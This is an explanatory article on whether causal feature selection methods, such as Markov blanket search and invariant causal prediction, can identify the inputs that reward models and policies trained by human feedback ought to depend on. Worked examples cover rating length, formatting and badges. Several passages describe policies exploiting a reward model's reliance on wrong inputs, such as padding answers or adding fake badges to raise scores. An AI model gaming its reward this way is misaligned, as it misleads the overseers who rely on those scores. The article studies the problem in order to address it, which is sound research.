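# Can causal feature selection specify what reward models and policies should depend on?

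## Reward models, policies and choosing inputs by cause

Causal feature selection is a group of statistical methods for finding which recorded variables cause a chosen target. Ordinary feature selection keeps any variable that helps prediction, whereas causal methods look for variables with a particular causal relation to the target, in the hope that a model built on them will keep working when conditions change. Some of these methods search for the target's Markov blanket, a set of variables such that, once their values are known, the other variables add no information about the target. Others compare data from several environments (settings in which some mechanisms may differ) and look for relations that stay the same in all of them.

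The methods come from statistics and genomics, but they are relevant to a problem in AI safety. Developers of many AI systems train a reward model on human judgements to score behaviour, then use the scores to train or select a policy, the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A reward model can predict human judgements well and still base its scores on the wrong things, such as the length of an answer. Developers would benefit from a procedure that took the data and returned the inputs a reward or a policy ought to depend on. Whether causal feature selection can do this depends on what "ought" means here, which the data may not determine.

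### Learning from comparisons and from experts

The commonly used method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. They wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players on goals that are hard to write as a formula. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the clip they preferred. One neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. Another, the policy, was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to behave in ways the reward model scored highly. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough.

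With language models, the clips become two answers, a and b, to the same prompt. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

A one-point lead in score means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the model to minimise −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over the dataset. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The loss does not include the rater's reasons, so using any property of the text that helps to predict the choice will lower it.

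The policy then learns to maximise the average score minus a penalty, β × KL(policy ‖ reference). The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Best-of-n sampling avoids the compute needed for this training by leaving the policy unchanged. It draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

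A policy can also learn without a reward model, by imitating an expert. Developers record what the expert observed and did, then fit the policy to make the expert's actions as probable as possible given the observations. Instruction tuning, in which a language model imitates preselected answers, works this way. The label (the recorded judgement or action that a model learns to predict) is then the expert's action instead of a preference. When a reward model relies on a wrong input, the policy trained with it learns to produce that input, whereas an imitation-trained policy that relies on a wrong input acts at the wrong moments.

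### Why low test error does not settle which inputs a model uses

Developers usually check a model on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, but good results can be weak evidence of how it will behave under other conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors with equally good held-out performance. In tests across computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed did equally well on held-out data but diverged on stress tests that changed the conditions.

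D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from what they call structural failure, in which the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use an input that will later be misleading. Their example is an image classifier for skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they already judged cancerous, so the ink carried real information about the diagnosis, some of it perhaps absent from the rest of the image. But the marks will be missing when a classifier is used to help make the diagnosis. More data from the same clinics would not have fixed the problem, because ink would have predicted cancer in that data too.

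Preference data have the same problem. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) built training sets from scored answers and varied the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following. The true reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. With a training correlation of 0.9, the reward model correctly predicted 67.6% of new preferences of the same kind, but only 57.8% when the correlation turned negative. The training correlation explains only part of that gap, since a model trained on uncorrelated data also dropped, from 69.3% to 64.5%. But across all the training sets, ordinary test accuracy varied by less than two points while accuracy on the shifted data varied by nearly seven, so a developer who checked only ordinary test accuracy would have seen almost none of the effect.

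Accuracy is still useful. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward models, found that its accuracy scores strongly predict how well a reward model performs in best-of-n sampling. The scores predict the results of full reinforcement learning less well, and those results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same base model.

### What optimisation does to a wrong input

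A model used only for prediction can stay accurate with a bad input for as long as the old correlations hold. They may not hold for a reward model, because the policy trained on it changes the answers that the reward model has to score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on most of them, and then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants. The gold score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, even though the optimiser is still picking answers for their high proxy scores.

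This curve alone is weak evidence about whether the proxy relies on a non-causal input. Gao and colleagues discuss how such reliance could arise: informativeness might make answers both longer and better, so that a proxy learns to reward length, and selecting on length then yields longer answers that are no better. But they expect this kind of error mostly to waste optimisation effort, and they attribute the actual decline mainly to answers drifting outside the range on which the proxy was trained.

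Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, look more directly at one input, the length of the answer. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, reinforcement learning raised the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments), and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. They then replaced the reward model with a reward for closeness to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. Language models judged those comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these judges may also favour long answers. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, about half the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length.

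More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the attainable gain in true reward grows no faster than roughly the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, however large the KL budget. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted that form closely. Under such a law, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to about the fourth power. Both scaling studies treat the gold model's score as the truth. Gao and colleagues state explicitly that their set-up excludes any mismatch between the labels and what people intend, which no number of labels would fix.

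### Causal graphs

We can use a causal graph to describe which inputs are the wrong ones. The graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes. The arrows never form a loop. *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2018) uses a small medical graph in which arrows run from smoking and genetics to lung cancer, and from lung cancer to coughing and fatigue.

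Smoking is a *direct cause*, or parent, of lung cancer in this graph. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If it also included tar in the lungs, smoking might act only through the tar. Coughing is a *descendant* of lung cancer, since a path of arrows leads from the disease to the cough. If someone sees a doctor because of the cough, the visit is a descendant too.

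An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. Getting people to stop smoking lowers the rate of cancer, whereas suppressing a cough with syrup doesn't affect the tumour. Yet in records of patients who received neither intervention, coughing may well predict cancer better than smoking does.

Two variables X and Y are *conditionally independent* given a third, S, if learning one gives no further information about the other once S is known, so that P(X, Y | S) = P(X | S)P(Y | S). If smoking leads to coughing only through lung cancer, then among people with lung cancer, smokers cough no more than non-smokers. Conditioning can also make independent variables dependent. Allergies also cause coughing, and may be unrelated to lung cancer in the general population. But among people who cough, those with an allergy are less likely to have lung cancer, because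 the allergy already explains the cough.

Under the Markov condition, every variable in a causal graph is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Many selection methods infer the graph's arrows from independences in the data. This inference needs further assumptions, including that no unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones.

### The rating example

Suppose a site collects answers to questions, and a rater gives each answer a score, Y. Each answer has correctness C, length L and an amount of formatting M, such as headings and bullet points. Longer answers tend to have more formatting. After the rating, the site awards a badge B, whose size roughly follows the score.

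Y = C + 0.5L + noise

M = L + noise

B = Y + noise

C, L and the three noise terms are independent of one another, and each has variance 1. The designers' intended reward depends on C alone, but the rater also likes length.

| Input | Correlation with Y | Weight in the best linear prediction from all four | Change in Y if someone raises the input by 1 | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness C | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 | intended cause |
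| Length L | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.5 | unwanted cause |
| Formatting M | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | correlate |
| Badge B | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0 | effect |

The badge is the best single predictor of the rating but does not influence it. Adding B to the two real causes halves the mean squared error, from 1 to 0.5, so the model that uses the badge does better on held-out ratings. The surgical ink was the same kind of predictor. Picking the top-scoring answers from the old records would work fairly well, because large badges go with correct answers there. But a new answer has no rating yet, so it has no genuine badge. A policy that can add a fake badge gains half a point of score per unit of badge without changing the answer's correctness.

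Formatting is harmless here only because the data include length. Among answers of equal length, formatting does not help predict the rating, so its weight is zero. If L and B were removed from the records, the best prediction would be C + 0.25M, and a reward model that learned it would score answers higher for having bullet points. If instead M always equaled L, C + 0.5L and C + 0.5M would have identical test error, and incidental details of training would determine which one the model learned, as in the underspecified pipelines described by D'Amour and colleagues.

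Length is different because it does affect the rating. Work on reward models often calls length "spurious" without saying whether it is a correlate or an unwanted cause. In Gao and colleagues' account of informativeness, length is a correlate. If raters like long answers, it is a cause, and a model that rewards length has learned the rater's behaviour correctly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that agreement with the user's own beliefs is among the strongest predictors of human preference. Such agreement also seems more like a cause of ratings than a mere correlate, though prediction alone cannot show this.

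It is also not obvious that length should have no effect on the reward. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) adopts a norm close to the one in the example, that length should not affect the reward on mathematics questions when correctness is held fixed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the right degree of conciseness differs between a summary and creative writing. Calling L unwanted is a decision by the designers about what the reward is for.

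The question is whether a selection method with records of C, L, M, B and Y can select only C, and what the designers would have to supply for it to do so. Excluding M requires a measurement of length, or an experiment that changes only formatting. Excluding B requires knowing the order of events, or making assumptions strong enough to recover it from the data. L is harder to exclude because it enters the equation for Y in the same way as C, with a smaller coefficient. If the rater had cared twice as much about length as about correctness, the intended reward would still be C, but the equation for Y would not show this.

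## What Markov blanket discovery finds, and when it fails

All the measured variables trivially form a Markov blanket of the target, since none are left to add information. Search methods therefore look for a *Markov boundary*, a blanket that stops being one if any variable is removed. Most papers use "blanket" for both.

A Markov boundary is defined, without reference to causes, as a smallest set of inputs that a perfect predictor would need. Yu and colleagues show that causal and ordinary feature selection both aim to find this set. Blanket discovery is a causal method because of a theorem about where the boundary lies in the causal graph.

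### Parents, children and spouses

By the Markov condition, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable, P(variable | its parents). Most factors do not contain the target Y, and they cancel when one works out the probability of Y given everything else. What remains is

P(Y | all other variables) ∝ P(Y | parents of Y) × ∏ P(child | parents of that child)

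where the product runs over the children of Y. The right-hand side contains Y's parents, its children, and the children's other parents, which this literature calls spouses. In the lung-cancer example, allergy is a spouse of the disease, because both cause coughing.

The survey *Causality-based Feature Selection* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives the assumptions that connect this set to data. Under *causal sufficiency*, every common cause of two measured variables is also measured, so the measured variables have their own graph that factorises in this way. Under *faithfulness*, every independence in the data reflects the graph rather than cancellation or coincidence. Each parent, child and spouse then carries information that the others lack, and the boundary is unique.

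Spouses can be strange inputs for a reward. Suppose the site in the rating example gave larger badges to older accounts, so that B = Y + A + noise, where A is account age. Account age would neither affect the rating nor correlate with it, but it would still belong to the boundary because it helps to work out how much of a badge's size came from the rating. Its weight in the best linear prediction would be −0.5, so a reward model with these inputs would give an answer a lower score if its author's account were older, with the other inputs held fixed.

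### A search on the rating example

The grow-shrink algorithm of Margaritis and Thrun (2000) was the first to find a boundary without learning the whole graph. It starts with an empty set and, in the growing phase, adds any variable that depends on the target given the current set, until none remains. In the shrinking phase, it removes any member that is independent of the target given the other members. *Algorithms for Large Scale Markov Blanket Discovery* (Tsamardinos and Aliferis, 2003) introduced IAMB, which improves the growing phase by adding at each step the variable most strongly associated with the target given the current set.

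If the noise in the rating example is Gaussian, partial correlation can measure that association. It is the correlation between what is left of two variables after a linear regression of each on the variables already in the set, and a value of zero means conditional independence. With unlimited data, IAMB would find these partial correlations with the rating:

| Set so far | C (correctness) | L (length) | M (formatting) | B (badge) | Step |
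|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.83 | add B |
| B | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.13 | in the set | add C |
| B, C | in the set | 0.32 | 0.22 | in the set | add L |
| B, C, L | in the set | in the set | 0 | in the set | stop growing |

IAMB adds the badge first. In the shrinking phase, each selected variable still has a nonzero partial correlation with the rating given the other two (0.71 for B, 0.50 for C, 0.32 for L), so IAMB keeps all three and returns {C, L, B}.

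Formatting stays out because it adds no information beyond length. Plain grow-shrink, which tests variables in arbitrary order, might have added M at the start, but its shrinking phase would have removed M once L had been added. The badge stays because it is a child, and length stays because, like correctness, it is a parent. IAMB has found the true boundary, but a reward model restricted to it would be just as vulnerable to fake badges as one trained on all four inputs. IAMB also doesn't label which members of the set are causes and which are effects.

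The search needs a lot of data because it conditions every test on the whole set found so far. For discrete variables, Yu and colleagues cite a rule of at least five records, on average, for each combination of values. With yes-or-no features, testing one more candidate against a set of ten requires about 20,000 records, and against a set of twenty about 21 million. Later algorithms condition on subsets of the current set, which requires less data but many more tests.

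### Candidates fixed before the label

A simple way to remove the badge is to exclude the target's descendants from the candidate inputs. *Causality and Robust Optimization* (Yabe, 2020) studies problems where this condition holds. The target then has no children or spouses among the candidates, so the product above reduces to its first factor and, under faithfulness, the boundary is exactly the set of direct causes. In the rating example, a search without the badge would add C, then L, and then find no further information in M.

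For a reward model that scores single answers, this ordering is often already known. The text exists before the rater reads it, so no property of the text can be an effect of that rating. Only later additions, such as badges, vote counts and edits, need to be excluded. The result {C, L} still includes the unwanted cause, and knowing the order of events doesn't help remove it.

Policies that act over time are harder. Each observation comes before the action it is paired with in the log but after the expert's earlier actions, so it contains their effects. A driver who braked a moment ago is usually still braking, for the same reasons, so a brake light on the dashboard predicts the present action very well. If the other inputs contained every reason for braking, the light would add no information and the search would drop it. But usually the driver saw something the camera missed, and the light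 is then the best available record of it. To exclude such inputs by timing alone, developers would need observations unaffected by the expert's earlier actions, and few exist after the first moments of an episode. With coarse timestamps, an observation may even include effects of the action it is meant to predict.

### Causes that only work together

Suppose a rater approves an answer when its tone, formal or casual, matches the prompt's. Half the prompts are formal, half the answers are formal, and the two are independent. The rater then approves half the answers of each tone and half the answers to each kind of prompt. IAMB starts with an empty set and finds that neither the answer's tone nor the prompt's is associated with approval. It therefore stops and returns the empty set, even though the two features together determine approval.

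In *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020) analyse a noisy version of this pattern, the logical function "exclusive or" (XOR). Any two of the three variables become dependent once the third is known. Because the pattern is symmetric, identifying which of the three is the effect requires outside information, such as the order of events.

With enough data, this failure occurs only when the prompts are split exactly evenly between formal and casual, but people who build datasets may choose that split deliberately. If 60% of prompts were formal, the rater would approve 60% of formal answers and 40% of casual ones, and the search would detect tone first and the prompt afterwards. The usual objection is that an exact balance has probability zero if the parameters are drawn at random from a smooth distribution. That assumption doesn't hold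 when someone balances the prompts on purpose. Raters also have ordinary reasons to care whether an answer matches its prompt, such as relevance.

Testing each candidate given *all* the others, instead of starting from an empty set, would catch the case where tone must match the prompt, since tone matters a great deal once the prompt is known. But with many features, such tests need far more data than anyone has. Designers could also supply "tone matches prompt" as a feature, if they thought of it, but it would be a function of two others, and Yabe points out that features engineered from existing ones themselves violate faithfulness.

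### Copies

In the earlier case where formatting always equals length, {C, L, B} and {C, M, B} would both be boundaries, and the order of testing would determine which one the search returned. Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013) note in *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* that faithful distributions have a single boundary but other distributions may have several. Text has many features that nearly duplicate one another, such as counts of words, characters and tokens.

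Yabe gives an example in which the choice matters. A shopkeeper raises the price of umbrellas on rainy days. Rain increases demand by more than the higher price reduces it. If the price depends only on rain, it reveals the weather exactly, and price alone is a valid boundary for demand. A model built on it will show demand rising with price. The model will predict well while the shopkeeper keeps pricing this way, but anyone who uses it to choose prices will raise them on a dry day and sell less. A reward model has the same problem when a policy starts to optimise against it.

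The TIE\* algorithm searches for every boundary instead of one. As *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* describes it, TIE\* finds a first boundary, removes some of its members from the data, searches again, checks whether the result is also a boundary of the original distribution, and repeats this for each new boundary it finds. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* applied TIE\* to gene-expression data and extracted many more maximally predictive, non-redundant sets of genes than earlier methods had. These sets remained predictive in independent datasets.

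The number of boundaries can grow quickly. If ten inputs each had three interchangeable versions, there would be 3^10, or 59,049, boundaries. Listing them all is still less misleading than reporting an arbitrary one, because the list shows developers where they have a choice to make. Every boundary on the list predicts the label equally well, so choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data or an intervention that changes one version of an input and leaves the others alone.

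### Hidden common causes

Causal sufficiency fails whenever an unrecorded variable influences both the label and an input. *Forward-Backward Selection with Early Dropping* (Borboudakis and Tsamardinos, 2019) describes the boundary in this case, using a graph in which a two-headed arrow connects any two variables that share a hidden cause. The boundary contains every variable adjacent to the target, and every variable reachable from it by a path on which each intermediate variable has arrowheads pointing at it from both sides. This includes the target's parents, children and spouses, as well as variables linked to the target by a chain of hidden causes and the parents of variables in such a chain.

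In the rating example, if the records lack length (L) and the badge, formatting (M) enters the boundary as a stand-in for length, as the previous section described. Suppose some answers also follow a house style, G, that adds formatting regardless of length, so that M = L + G + noise. The house style has nothing to do with the rating, but knowing it helps estimate how much of the formatting came from length. G therefore enters the boundary too, and the best prediction becomes C + 0.25M − 0.25G. Restricting the candidates to variables that precede the rating would exclude neither M nor G, because both precede it.

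Borboudakis and Tsamardinos prove that their algorithm finds the Markov boundary even with hidden variables, provided that it keeps reconsidering dropped variables until nothing changes, the independence tests are perfect, and a form of faithfulness holds. But when there are hidden variables, the selected variables can't reliably be interpreted as causes and effects. This problem must be common with human ratings, because raters respond to much that no feature list records.

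### Data from competent agents

The case for faithfulness rests on cancellation being a coincidence. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that it is not a coincidence in control systems, a large class that includes thermostats and cars' cruise control. A control system acts to keep some quantity at a set value despite outside influences. If it works, it removes the correlations from which causal discovery starts.

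Kennaway simulated a very simple controller. Its output O changes at a rate proportional to the error, and the controlled quantity P is the sum of the output and an outside disturbance D:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

Here R is the set value, which Kennaway held at 0, and k is a constant. The controller senses only P, so the disturbance can affect its output only through P. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the output had a correlation of 0.002 with P and −0.999 with the disturbance. The disturbance had a correlation of 0.043 with P, too small to distinguish from zero in these runs.

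More data would not help. The controller holds P so close to the set value that little variation is left. The output is built up from the accumulated error, so the error determines the output's rate of change, and Kennaway proves that over a long enough period a bounded quantity has no correlation with its own rate of change. Changing the parameters did not restore the missing correlations either. Causal graphs of this kind have no loops, so the theory does not cover a feedback loop unless each moment is recorded as a separate variable, and the samples must then be close together in time. In another of Kennaway's examples, a randomly varying voltage fully determines the current through a capacitor, but samples taken too far apart show no dependence of any kind between the two.

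Expert demonstrations often come from this kind of system. One example is a skilled driver holding a car in its lane in a crosswind, where O is the steering, P is the position in the lane and D is the wind. The driver watches the lane, but in the records the wind predicts the steering almost perfectly and the lane position doesn't predict it at all. With exact measurements of both, a blanket search would add lane position after the wind, but for the wrong reason. A regression would find O = P − D, which is a rearrangement of P = O + D, the equation that describes how steering moves the car. A policy that used this relation would not control the car's position, because substituting O = P − D into P = O + D gives P = P, which is true of any position in the lane.

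Even that link weakens sharply when part of the disturbance can't be measured. When Kennaway treated a tenth of the disturbance's variance as unmeasurable, the correlation between P and the output plus the measured disturbance fell from 1 to 0.13, and better control lowers it further. A policy that steers only by the measured wind has a different problem, because it doesn't counteract any disturbance it doesn't measure.

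Preference data could have the same form. A good writer adds explanation until an answer is clear, so clarity barely varies, while the amount of explanation varies with the difficulty of the question. Ratings of such answers would provide little evidence about clarity, even if raters cared about nothing else.

Interventions help, but an experimenter who pushes on a controlled quantity must either overpower the controller, and so observe it in an abnormal state, or have the push cancelled like any other disturbance. In Kennaway's example, a candle placed beside a room thermostat leaves the thermostat no warmer and cools the rest of the room. Still, when a quantity doesn't move as it should, that is a useful sign that something is controlling it.

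### Independence tests and finite samples

So far we have assumed that we know which variables are independent. In practice, the search has to test for independence in a finite sample, and *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no test can do this well in general when the conditioning variable is continuous. If a test of whether X and Y are independent given Z gives a false positive at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which they are independent, then it also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever form the dependence takes and however large the sample. This is because a continuous Z can carry information in arbitrarily fine detail, so a finite sample never rules out that some complicated function of Z accounts for the association. The theorem does not apply if Z takes only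 a few values, because one can test within each value separately.

A useful test therefore has to assume something about how X and Y vary with Z. Shah and Peters propose a test that regresses X on Z and Y on Z, then checks whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. It is valid if the regressions are accurate enough, which is an easier assumption to judge. For formatting given length, the test would compare the parts of formatting and of the rating that length does not predict. If formatting and the rating both level off for long answers but the analyst fits straight lines, both sets of residuals contain the same curve, and formatting seems to matter when it does not. An analyst with one conditioning variable can plot the data and see the curve, but this is much less feasible with hundreds of neural-network features.

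Finite samples also weaken the argument that violations of faithfulness have probability zero, because a search goes wrong whenever a real dependence is too weak to detect, even if it doesn't cancel exactly. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how common these near-violations are. In one simulation they drew random linear graphs of ten variables, with about two neighbours each and effect sizes spread evenly between −1 and 1. They checked whether any pair of variables that the graph leaves dependent had a correlation or partial correlation weaker than a threshold. Nearly all the graphs contained such a pair at a threshold of 0.1, about 90% at 0.01, and about 70% at 0.001. Detecting a correlation of 0.001 takes about a million records, since the smallest detectable correlation is roughly one over the square root of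 the sample size.

These figures overstate the risk to a blanket search, which tests only some of the pairs in a graph. They also depend on effect sizes being evenly spread. Uhler and colleagues found that excluding small effects made near-violations less common in sparse graphs. This made little difference in dense graphs, because many paths connect each pair and even large effects can cancel.

Cancellation can also cause a search to assign the wrong causal roles to the variables it finds. Marx and colleagues recount a well-known example in which contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis. If the two effects cancel, pills and thrombosis look unrelated. IAMB would still find both causes of thrombosis, because it adds pregnancy first, and the effect of the pills is detectable once pregnancy is known. But the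 same independences fit a graph in which pills and thrombosis both cause pregnancy.

Uhler and colleagues note that the trouble comes from not knowing the causal order. Analysts who know the order face only the ordinary problem of testing whether each possible direct effect is zero. Developers therefore have a second reason, besides removing effects of the label, to restrict the candidates by time wherever they can.

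### Weaker forms of faithfulness

Marx and colleagues handled the matching case by letting the search consider pairs of variables. They proved that a modified grow-shrink algorithm recovers the boundary under an assumption weaker than faithfulness, which allows a member of the boundary to be detectable only in combination with one other variable.

*High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) extends the idea to larger combinations. If a set S does not separate X from Y in the graph, its *k-order faithfulness* assumption requires some group of at most k other variables such that X and Y are dependent given that group together with any subset of S. With k = 1, this covers the case of tone and prompt. With k = 2, it covers a label that depends on whether an odd number of three features are present, where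 no single feature or pair carries any information about the label.

Their algorithm, kOMB, grows its set by looking for a variable with up to k companions and adding the whole group. In the matching example with k = 1, it would test tone given the prompt, find the dependence and add both. Beyond the relaxed assumption, its guarantee requires that whenever some subset of the current set makes two variables independent, a subset of limited size does too. For the shrinking phase to remove every false member, the companions that reveal each true member must also be in the boundary.

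The gains are clear on small problems built to be difficult. Lee and colleagues generated 100 records at a time from networks of four variables and scored the recovered boundaries from 0 to 1, combining the share of true members found with the share of found members that were true. On the odd-number problem, ordinary grow-shrink scored 0.025, kOMB with k = 1 scored 0.05, and kOMB with k = 2 scored 1. Using k = 2 also raised the score from 0.31 to 1 when the label depended on exactly one of three features being present, even though that network is faithful and grow-shrink recovers it with 1,000 records. With 100 records, chance patterns in the sample hide dependences that can still be detected using larger combinations.

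Searching over combinations of variables takes more computation and makes the tests less reliable. In the worst case, running time grows with the number of variables to the power k + 1. With 1,000 candidates and k = 2, there are about half a billion combinations of a candidate and its companions. At the 1% significance level that Lee and colleagues use, about five million of them would pass a single test by chance in data with no real dependence. Larger combinations also leave fewer samples for each set of values. On Barley, a standard test network whose variables take many values, moving from k = 1 to k = 2 lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.31 and raised the running time from 58 seconds to 336, while older algorithms took one or two seconds.

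Relaxing faithfulness in this way also does not help when some features are copies of others, because several Markov blankets are then correct. It does not distinguish correctness from length either, because both are parents of the target.

Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, stop relying on exact independence because no finite dataset can distinguish an approximate failure of faithfulness from an exact one. They instead assume *naturalness*, meaning that the strength of an observed association limits the strength of the causal dependence behind it. The tightness of this limit varies by field, and they estimate it from randomised experiments on similar problems. So far they have applied naturalness only to deciding whether hidden common causes can be ruled out for one cause and one outcome, and without experiments the answer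 rests on a prior guess. For ratings, the experiments would involve rewriting answers to change a single property and collecting new ratings.

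## What invariance across environments identifies

Invariance methods separate the records by environment, such as a site, a month or a group of users, instead of pooling them as a Markov blanket search does. They assume that a change in one part of a system usually disturbs many of the target's correlations with other variables but leaves the mechanism that produces the target unchanged. For example, if a site starts awarding badges more erratically, badge size predicts the rating less well, but raters respond to correctness and length as they did before.

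### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP). In its linear form, ICP assumes that the target in every environment follows

Y = μ + γ·X(S\*) + ε

where S\* is the set of direct causes and X(S\*) their values. The constant μ, the coefficients γ and the distribution of the noise ε must be the same everywhere, and the noise must be independent of the direct causes. Everything else may change, including the distribution of the inputs and the way the target influences its own effects. The analyst needs to know which environment each record came from, but not what differed between the environments.

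ICP has two steps:

1. For every subset of the inputs, test at significance level α whether the target has the same distribution given that subset in all environments.
2. Report the inputs that appear in every subset the test accepted.

For linear models, Peters and colleagues suggest fitting one regression to all the data and checking whether its errors have the same mean and variance in every environment. A slower alternative is to fit the regression to all but one environment and check whether its errors in the omitted environment are larger than noise would explain.

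With probability at least 1 − α, the set ICP reports contains only direct causes. This is because S\* is one of the subsets tested, and a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever the test accepts S\*, the intersection cannot contain anything outside S\*, whatever mistakes the test makes about the other subsets. ICP therefore needs no correction for the number of tests. The guarantee also doesn't require faithfulness, the assumption that caused trouble for blanket searches.

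But the reported set may be empty. This happens when all the data come from one environment, because there are then no environments to compare and even the empty subset passes. Peters and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, new environments can add to the causes ICP identifies but never remove any.

### Two environments for the rating example

Suppose the site in the rating example has two sections. In the first, the variances of correctness C, length L and the badge noise are all 1, as before. In the second they are 2, 4 and 4. Raters behave identically in both sections, and formatting M is still length plus noise of variance 1. With unlimited data, regressions of the rating on some of the 16 subsets give these results:

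| Inputs | Coefficients, section 1 | Coefficients, section 2 | Error variance in each | ICP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 2.25, 4 | reject |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.25, 2 | reject |
| L | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2, 3 | reject |
| B | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69, 2 | reject |
| C, M | 1, 0.25 | 1, 0.4 | 1.13, 1.2 | reject |
| C, L, B | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.8 | reject |
| C, L | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 | accept |
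| C, L, M | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1 | accept |

The other eight subsets also fail. The two accepted subsets have C and L in common, so ICP reports {C, L}.

ICP drops the badge because its weight in the best prediction depends on its noise, which differs between the two sections. The best prediction is a weighted average of the badge and the forecast C + 0.5L. If the badge's noise has variance v, its weight is 1/(1 + v), which is a half in the first section and a fifth in the second. ICP thus removes an effect of the rating without information about the order of events, which a blanket search could not do. It drops formatting because a set without formatting passes.

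Length stays. Raters respond to it in the same way in both sections, and that stability is all ICP tests.

The result also depends on which inputs' variances differ between sections. If the variance of length had been 1 in both sections, {C} alone would have passed, because unrecorded variation in length would have added the same amount of error in each. ICP would then have reported {C}, the intended reward. If the variance of correctness had been constant instead, ICP would have reported {L}. Neither result would be false, since each contains only direct causes. Adding a third section in which both variances were different would bring back {C, L}. Someone who wanted to get {C} by keeping the variance of length constant across environments would already have to know that length was the unwanted cause.

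Peters and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to identify every direct cause if the noise of all the inputs changes at once, by random amounts. Sometimes changing the noise of one input is enough. For instance, if correctness also influenced length, changing only the noise in length would usually reveal both causes, because omitting either one would leave a relation that differed between environments.

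### Choosing environments for ratings

Analysts can create environments by splitting a single dataset on a variable. Peters and colleagues show that the guarantee holds for any split on a variable that the target does not influence, such as one fixed earlier in time. Prompt topic and request month would normally qualify. Splitting on badge size would not be valid because the rating influences it, and selecting records by an effect of the rating changes how the rating relates to its causes.

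Hidden common causes can also break the assumption, though ICP sometimes detects this. If the site had not recorded length, a blanket search would have used formatting as a proxy. In the two sections above, no subset of C, M and B passes, so the analyst can infer that something is missing. This inference is possible only if the hidden cause varies between environments.

The assumption that raters behave identically everywhere is harder to defend. Different sections of a site may attract different raters, and a company may change its instructions to them. Suppose the raters in the second section ignore length. Then {C, L} fails because the coefficient on length falls from 0.5 to 0, and {C} fails because its error variance falls from 1.25 to 1. ICP accepts no set. Yet when correctness is the only predictor, its coefficient is 1 in both sections. A weaker criterion that compared only coefficients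 would accept {C} and no other non-empty set.

So disagreement among raters can help exclude an unwanted cause, if they disagree about length but agree about correctness. This works in this example because correctness and length are independent. If longer answers tended to be more correct, leaving out length would distort the coefficient on correctness by different amounts in the two sections. If raters also disagreed about what makes an answer correct, the same criterion would exclude correctness, the input the designers wanted.

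### The full family of invariant sets

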